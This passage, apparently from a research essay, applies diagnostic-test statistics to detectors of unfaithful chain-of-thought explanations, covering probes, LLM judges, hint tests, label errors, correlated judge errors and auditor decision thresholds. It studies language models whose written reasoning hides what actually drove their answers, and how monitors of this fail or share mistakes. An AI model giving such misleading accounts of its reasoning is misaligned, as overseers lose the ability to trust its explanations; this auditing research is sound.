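The table also understates her difficulty, because it gives each group its own cut-off. She often won't know which answers are right, and will have to use a single cut-off for all of them. Suppose that faithful explanations of wrong answers score 0.6 standard deviations higher, on average, than faithful explanations of right answers. This figure is a guess, but it reproduces two published results almost exactly: the judge's overall AUROC of 0.782 and its AUROC of 0.684 for picking out wrong answers. A cut-off with a specificity of 90 percent on right answers then has a specificity of only 75 percent on wrong ones. Its sensitivity on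 wrong answers is 49 percent, its PPV 62 percent and its NPV 64 percent. As in the medical review, specificity is lower where the condition is more common.

These figures are rough because the real judge gave 98 percent of explanations one of only seven scores. Its scores were therefore far from a smooth curve, and there may be no cut-off that gives a specificity of exactly 90 percent.

### Explanations made unfaithful on purpose

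Human labels are scarce, so researchers often produce unfaithful explanations themselves. This is similar to a case–control study in medicine, which recruits sick and healthy people separately. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, such studies tend to pick people whose condition is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. The infection study with a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent was a case–control study.

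Angdembay and colleagues checked whether artificial unfaithfulness resembles the kind that annotators find. They produced two artificial kinds:

- For instructed rationalisations, they told a model the correct answer and asked it for convincing steps that led there.
- For hint-driven explanations, they gave a hint to a model that had answered wrongly, and kept the explanation if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

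They then trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input) to tell each artificial kind from genuine solutions, and applied the probes to the human-labelled explanations. The table gives the resulting AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over its layers.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on annotated wrong answers | AUROC on annotated right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalisations | 0.431 | 0.557 |
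| Hint-driven explanations | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the 0.616 was significantly better than chance. Yet when tested on instructed rationalisations themselves, probes could tell them from genuine solutions in all seven models, with an AUROC as high as 0.81. A developer who reported a test's sensitivity on such explanations would have impressive figures that might not apply to other kinds.

Hint-driven explanations are a better but still unreliable substitute. For Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on hints in mathematics problems failed on both annotated groups. Probes trained on hints in logic questions did slightly better than chance on wrong answers (0.553), in an analysis the researchers call exploratory. The hint-trained probe for Llama worked on wrong answers, which is odd because every hint-driven explanation ended in a right answer. Angdembay and colleagues couldn't identify what the hint-driven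 and wrong-answer explanations have in common.

All of this concerns probes, and other kinds of test may carry over better or worse. Mistakes in the human labels would also distort the comparison, because a probe that detected real unfaithfulness would score poorly if the annotators had missed it.

### SIFT and the effect of random seeds

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, tests the same question on a larger scale. It compares how well detectors work in familiar and unfamiliar settings, using 14,996 explanations from eight kinds of model on four sets of problems. Every existing detector's AUROC fell by at least 0.15 in unfamiliar settings. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing, when the language changed. AUROCs were between 0.58 and 0.66 when detectors were moved to another model of the same family, and between 0.52 and 0.60 when they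 were moved from open models to closed ones. Training on three or four models instead of one raised the figure to 0.65.

Mohammad and colleagues also measured how often a detector changes its verdict when it shouldn't. They altered explanations in ways that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing them, and counted the changed verdicts. Then they repeated the runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a computation's random choices. They attribute over 80 percent of the instability to the seeds. The alterations themselves changed 5.0 percent of verdicts for one existing detector and 7.4 percent for SIFT, the detector they had built to resist such changes. Before the experiment, they had predicted more than 25 percent. They conclude that random variation is the main obstacle to reliable detection and that averaging several runs is an easy remedy.

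Their mathematics explains why a detector with a high AUROC can still give unstable verdicts. AUROC depends on how the detector ranks all the explanations, while a verdict changes only if the score is near the cut-off. If the scores are normally distributed and centred on the cut-off, and an irrelevant change moves each score up or down by half a standard deviation, about 19 percent of verdicts will change. These are borderline cases, like those in the diabetes example.

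Some of the paper's claims conflict, however. The claim that seeds caused over 80 percent of the instability can't apply to SIFT. If it did, the 7.4 percent due to alterations would be less than a fifth of SIFT's total instability, so the total would exceed 37 percent. SIFT reportedly had 64 percent fewer changed verdicts than the best single-run competitor, so that competitor would have changed more than 100 percent of its verdicts. According to the abstract, SIFT also reduces the instability that alterations cause, but its 7.4 percent is higher than the other detector's 5.0 percent.

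The paper's overall robustness score has a similar problem, because its formula multiplies by the share of explanations on which a detector returns a verdict, so the score can't be higher than that share. SIFT returns no verdict on 51 percent of explanations when it has to guarantee its error rate, which limits its score to 0.49. The advertised score of 0.72 must come from a setting without that guarantee. A simple average of four runs scored 0.71.

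The loss on transfer is the more useful result for an auditor, and it agrees with what Angdembay and colleagues found. It also counts against the preprint's conclusion that random variation matters more than the change of population. Seeds vary as much in the old population as in the new one, so they can't easily explain why every detector did worse after the transfer. Averaging several runs would make a detector's results more consistent, but its sensitivity in the new population could still be very different from the published figure.

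### Errors in the reference standard

Wrong labels can also change a test's measured error rates, even when the test and the explanations stay the same. An auditor could easily confuse this bias with the spectrum effect, but Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list the two separately in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

Suppose a test flags every unfaithful explanation and passes every faithful one. The annotators who check it also recognise every unfaithful explanation, but they label 2 percent of the faithful ones as unfaithful. The test correctly passes those explanations, but each pass is counted as a miss. The table shows the result for 100,000 explanations.

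| Base rate | Truly unfaithful | Faithful but labelled unfaithful | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1,600 | 93% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,900 | 72% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 34% |

At a base rate of 1 percent, wrong labels outnumber truly unfaithful explanations by almost two to one, and a perfect test seems to miss two thirds of the unfaithful explanations. If the auditor used that miss rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction, she would change a correct base rate of 1 percent to 3 percent.

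The opposite mistake, labeling unfaithful explanations as faithful, distorts a test's apparent specificity most when unfaithfulness is common. If annotators overlook 10 percent of the unfaithful explanations, a perfect test will still flag them, and those flags will be counted as false positives. The test's apparent specificity would be 92 percent at a base rate of 45 percent, but 99.9 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a paper on screening trials, likewise finds that missed cases bias specificity more as a disease becomes more common.

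A labeling error rate of 2 percent is realistic. The FaithCoT-Bench release gives each explanation two labels, a yes-or-no faithfulness label and a code that combines faithfulness with the answer's correctness. Angdembay and colleagues found that the two conflict for 56 of 1,303 explanations. Among the 682 right answers whose code means "faithful", the yes-or-no label is "unfaithful" for 17, or 2.5 percent. The benchmark's documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers until late July 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

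Revising the labels can matter as much as changing the population. Between the benchmark's original paper and the later release, the base rate among right answers fell from 23 to 14 percent. With the earlier illustration's sensitivity of 0.53 and specificity of 0.90, the PPV would drop from 62 to 45 percent. The researchers couldn't repeat their analysis with the old labels, which are no longer public.

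Wrong labels can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge flags the 1,000 unfaithful explanations in the last row of the table and also the 1,980 that the annotators wrongly labeled unfaithful. Its flags match every label, so its sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 100 percent, but only 34 percent of its flags are right. Ransohoff and Feinstein saw this danger when a test and a diagnosis aren't independent. The GPT-4o-mini judge could have this problem because it read the same text as the annotators, and its instructions described unfaithfulness in much the same terms as theirs. Some of its AUROC of 0.830 on right answers may come from making the same mistakes as the annotators.

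Labels from an experiment avoid this problem because they don't depend on how suspicious the text looks. The experimenter labels an explanation unfaithful if a hint demonstrably changed the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint. But a sensitivity measured with these labels applies only to unfaithful explanations that a hint produced, and an auditor may be looking for other kinds.

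## What a flagged or passed explanation tells an auditor

An auditor who doesn't know the exact base rate can still estimate a range for the chance that an explanation is unfaithful. For an explanation from an ordinary conversation with no planted hint, she might put the base rate between 1 and 15 percent, based on the rates found for factual comparisons and for decisions about people. If her test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, a flagged explanation has a 7.5 to 59 percent chance of being unfaithful, and one that passes has a 0.2 to 3.8 percent chance.

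### Why the honest report is an interval

The auditor could turn the range into a single number by assigning a probability to each base rate. The chance that a flagged explanation is unfaithful then depends only on the average base rate, weighted by those probabilities. If she treats every value from 1 to 15 percent as equally likely, the average is 8 percent and the chance is 41 percent. If she thinks a rate between 1 and 2 percent is as likely as one between 2 and 4, and so on up the range, the average is 5.2 percent and the chance is 30 percent. The evidence doesn't favour either assumption, and the interval doesn't depend on either.

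The economist Charles Manski published intervals of this kind for Covid-19 antibody tests in 2020. He treated sensitivity and specificity as known and bounded only the base rate, according to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), which extends the method to tests with uncertain error rates. The next table gives such intervals for the illustrative test.

| What the auditor knows only as a range | Chance of unfaithfulness after a flag | After a pass |
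|---|---|---|
| Base rate (1–15%) | 7.5–59% | 0.2–3.8% |
| Base rate and sensitivity (70–90%) | 6.6–61% | 0.1–5.6% |
| Base rate and specificity (85–95%) | 5.1–74% | 0.2–4.0% |
| All three | 4.5–76% | 0.1–5.9% |

Doubt about specificity mostly affects how to read a flag, and doubt about sensitivity mostly affects how to read a pass. The last row assumes that the worst values can all occur together, but the auditor's own results may rule that out. If the test flags 12 percent of the explanations she gives it, its specificity must be at least 88 percent, and only some combinations of the other values would produce that share of flags. The range for the probability that a flagged explanation is unfaithful then narrows to between 5.8 and 63 percent.

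### The likelihood ratio wall

For a flag to settle the matter by itself, the test would have to be far better. The odds after a flag are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, so to reach a target PPV a test needs:

likelihood ratio ≥ [target PPV / (1 − target PPV)] × [(1 − base rate) / base rate]

For a PPV of 90 percent at a base rate of 1 percent, a test's sensitivity must be at least 9 × 99 = 891 times its false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the false positive rate could be no higher than 0.80 / 891, or about 9 false flags in 10,000 faithful explanations, compared with 1,000 for the illustrative test.

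| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for a 50% PPV | For a 90% PPV | False flags allowed per 10,000 faithful explanations (90% PPV, sensitivity 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 51 | 157 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 99 |
| 5% | 19 | 171 | 47 |
| 2% | 49 | 441 | 18 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 9 |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this formula to the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offense if released before trial. Between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants are arrested for one. At a rate of 3 percent, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that existing tools achieve between 2 and 6. The same requirement applies to any method that produces a flag, including human judgement.

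Developers often recalibrate a tool by rescaling its scores so that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Pollanen also proves that this doesn't change the likelihood ratio as long as the scores stay in the same order, because each cut-off still separates the same people. The same would be true of a judge's suspicion scores for explanations.

A stricter cut-off raises the likelihood ratio but lowers sensitivity. If the illustrative test's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for faithful and unfaithful explanations, then to reach a ratio of 891 the auditor would need a cut-off so high that the test caught only about 3 percent of unfaithful explanations. Among 100,000 explanations, 1,000 of them unfaithful, the test would correctly flag about 33 and wrongly flag about 4.

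If an auditor has the score for an explanation, she should use it instead of the verdict, because the score contains more information. Under the same assumption, flags have an average likelihood ratio of 8, but a score just above the original cut-off has a ratio of only 1.6, while a score three standard deviations above the average for faithful explanations has a ratio of 61. At a base rate of 1 percent, the chance that the explanation is unfaithful is 1.6 percent with the lower score and 38 percent with the higher one. If a judge uses only a handful of different scores, a researcher with enough labelled explanations could estimate the ratio for each score directly.

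### What a second test adds

A second test can add evidence. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two flags from tests as good as the illustrative one have a combined ratio of 64, which raises a 1 percent chance of unfaithfulness to 39 percent. *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020) shows that the number of positive results needed to reach a given PPV is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the test's likelihood ratio. With these tests, the auditor would need four flags in a row to raise a 1 percent chance above 90 percent, but just 41 percent of unfaithful explanations would receive all four.

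If both tests err on exactly the same explanations, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 7.5 percent. Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between the two verdicts among explanations with the same true status, then:

share of unfaithful explanations that both tests flag = 0.80² + r × 0.80 × 0.20

share of faithful explanations that both tests flag = 0.10² + r × 0.10 × 0.90

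| Correlation r | Likelihood ratio of two flags | Chance of unfaithfulness, base rate 1% | Base rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 39% | 92% |
| 0.07 | 40 | 29% | 88% |
| 0.21 | 23 | 19% | 80% |
| 0.56 | 12 | 11% | 68% |
| 1 | 8 | 7.5% | 59% |

Even a small correlation between two tests' errors makes a flag from both much weaker evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Independent tests would rarely both flag a faithful explanation, so a few shared mistakes multiply the rate at which they do.

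The same thing happens in medicine. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give results for 1,309 patients with symptoms who twice took a test for blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Of the 138 patients whose first test was positive, 9 had cancer (6.5 percent). If the two tests' errors were independent, about 39 percent of patients with two positive results would be expected to have cancer, but only 8 of the 71 did (11 percent). Among patients without cancer, the correlation between the two results was 0.48. The 11 percent is uncertain because so few patients had cancer, but its 95 percent interval, about 6 to 21 percent, is far below 39 percent.

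Shared errors also make two passes weaker evidence of faithfulness. At a base rate of 15 percent, one pass would lower the chance of unfaithfulness to 3.8 percent, and a second, independent pass would lower it to 0.9 percent. But when two tests tend to make the same errors, the second is less sensitive to cases the first missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. Published error rates seldom show how much the errors overlap. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other.

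### Which faithfulness tests share errors

Two language-model judges are a poor pair of tests because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured the correlation between judges' errors in choosing the better of two answers. The correlation averaged 0.21 among ten judges built on small open models. Among three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), it was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These three were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, so high accuracy didn't make their errors independent. If the errors of faithfulness judges also had a correlation of 0.56, two flags would raise a 1 percent chance that an explanation is unfaithful to only 11 percent.

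Choosing judges from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer, but in the newer study the correlation was about the same among leading judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). The correlation between a leading judge and a small open one was only 0.07, but the open judges were right just 66 percent of the time, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2 if they err equally often in both directions. A second flag from such a judge would raise the chance from 7.5 to about 14 percent even if its errors were fully independent.

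A different kind of automated judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" at grading against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may come from incorrect labels, since the human raters disagreed with each other on some items.

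Tests that edit the written reasoning are likely to falsely flag the same explanations, because all of them can give wrong results when the model rebuilds its answer. An auditor should treat flags from two such tests as little more evidence than a flag from one.

A judge raises false flags because the text looks suspicious, while a step-removal test raises them for other reasons. One flag from each should therefore count for more than two flags from judges, provided that each test is better than chance in the auditor's population. But both tests are likely to pass a smooth argument for a hinted answer, so two passes are weak evidence against a hidden cue. An auditor looking for a hidden cue would do better to add a hint test, or to change the suspected cue and ask the question again.

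Low agreement between two tests doesn't show that their errors are independent. Two of Young's classifiers agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.06) on explanations that followed an expert's opinion, mainly because only one of them counted a mention of the expert as enough.

The same problem affects a comparison in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's test finds features inside a model that are active both when it answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought, removes them, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. On logic questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the scores had a correlation of about 0.10 with tests that edit the reasoning and 0.25 with the unlearning test. The researchers conclude that their test measures something the others don't. They left out hint tests, whose yes-or-no labels don't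 suit a rank correlation.

Two good tests of the same property should have a correlation higher than 0.10, because the results of both depend on whether the property is present. At the base rates that annotators found for logic questions in FaithCoT-Bench (18 to 38 percent), two tests like the illustrative one would have a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 even if their errors were independent. The correlation of 0.10 therefore suggests that at least one test is weak or measures something else. Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.30 with a circuit-tracing metric on which a higher score means less faithful. This positive correlation means the two metrics tended to disagree, unless Wang and colleagues reversed the circuit-tracing score first.

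The auditor can avoid these guesses if someone runs both tests on the same labelled explanations and counts how often both flag a faithful one. This takes a large sample. If 8 of 794 faithful explanations received two flags, the 95 percent interval for the true rate of double flags among faithful explanations would run from 0.5 to 2 percent. If 64 percent of unfaithful explanations receive two flags and the base rate is 1 percent, the chance that an explanation with two flags is unfaithful could then be anywhere from 25 to 56 percent.

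### Why checking only the flags isn't enough

An auditor who can't label everything will naturally send only the flagged explanations to experts, which gives her a sound estimate of the test's PPV but no information about its sensitivity. Suppose she tests 10,000 explanations, of which 500 are unfaithful, and the illustrative test flags 400 of these and 950 faithful ones. The experts check all 1,350 flags and find that 30 percent are correct, so she estimates the PPV at 30 percent. The experts' results would be the same if the 8,650 explanations that passed included no unfaithful ones, which would make the sensitivity 100 percent, or 1,000 unfaithful ones, which would make it 29 percent.

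If she calculated sensitivity from the checked explanations alone, it would be 100 percent, because every unfaithful explanation among them was flagged. Statisticians call this verification bias. A familiar medical example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, because doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with high results. The mistake used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent of them. METR's count of three unfaithful explanations has a similar gap.

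Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 for cases where doctors check only some of the people tested. For each test result, it applies the proportion of sick people among those checked to those who weren't. This requires some checked cases with negative results, so the auditor also has to send the experts a random sample of the explanations that passed.

Suppose the auditor checks 500 passed explanations and finds 6 unfaithful. A passed explanation in the population then has an estimated 1.2 percent chance of being unfaithful, which implies that the test missed about 104 unfaithful explanations among all 8,650 passes. The test's estimated sensitivity is 400 / 504, or 79 percent, and the estimated base rate is 5 percent.

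The sensitivity estimate is based on only six explanations. The 95 percent interval for their share of the passes is 0.4 to 2.6 percent, so the sensitivity could be from 64 to 91 percent. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns about cases like this, where very few of the checked negatives turn out to be positive.

The sample must also be random. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values are unbiased if only the test result determines which patients get checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. If the experts chose passes that looked odd to them, they would probably find more unfaithful explanations than in a random sample, and the auditor would underestimate how often a pass is correct.

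### How costs set the threshold

What she should do with one explanation depends on the costs of being wrong. If p is the chance that it is unfaithful, accepting the answer has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false flag. Rejecting is better when:

p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

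Suppose that accepting a diagnosis with an unfaithful explanation costs a hospital 100 units on average, and rejecting one with a faithful explanation costs 50. Rejecting then has the lower expected cost when the probability that the explanation is unfaithful is above 50 / 150, or 33 percent. For a flagged explanation, that probability ranges from 7.5 to 59 percent depending on the base rate, so the auditor needs to know whether the base rate is above or below about 6 percent to decide whether to reject.

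The auditor's third option is to examine the explanation more closely. If this counts as a loss of 3 units and always shows whether the explanation is faithful, it is better than accepting when p is above 3 percent and better than rejecting when p is below 94 percent. The whole range of p for a flagged explanation lies between these limits, so the auditor should examine it more closely, and a better estimate of the base rate wouldn't change that decision.

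Passes are now the harder case because their range, 0.2 to 3.8 percent, includes the 3 percent threshold. A closer look is worthwhile only if the base rate is above about 12 percent. In *Patient Care under Uncertainty in Normal and COVID-19 Times*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Manski considers doctors who can't establish which of two treatments is better. He argues that no way of choosing is optimal, but some are reasonable. One reasonable rule is to pick the action whose worst possible loss, compared with the best action, is smallest. By this rule, the auditor should accept a passed explanation, because the loss from accepting it could be at most 0.8 units more than from checking it, while the loss from checking it could be up to 2.8 units more than from accepting it.

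A low PPV is acceptable when a flag only triggers a cheap check. Finding one unfaithful explanation takes 1 / PPV checks on average, which is about 13 at a base rate of 1 percent and fewer than 2 at 15 percent. If each check cost one or two dollars, like the automated investigations by Karvonen and colleagues, finding one would cost at most about 27 dollars.

Using the flag itself as grounds for a serious decision, such as withdrawing a model or publicly accusing its developer of hiding how it works, is a different matter. Pollanen compares the courts' tools with legal standards of proof. In a survey, American federal judges put "more likely than not" at about 55 percent on average and "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75 percent. At current likelihood ratios, a "high risk" label is right only 8 to 17 percent of the time, and Pollanen proposes printing this on the report that the judge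 reads. A similar notice for the illustrative faithfulness test would have to give a wide range, because a flag is right somewhere between 1 time in 13 and 3 times in 5.

Tolerating false flags also makes sense only if the closer review is more accurate than the test. A reviewer who only rereads the chain of thought may make the same mistake as the judge that flagged it. Removing the suspected cue and asking the model again several times would give her evidence from outside the text about whether the cue affected the answer.
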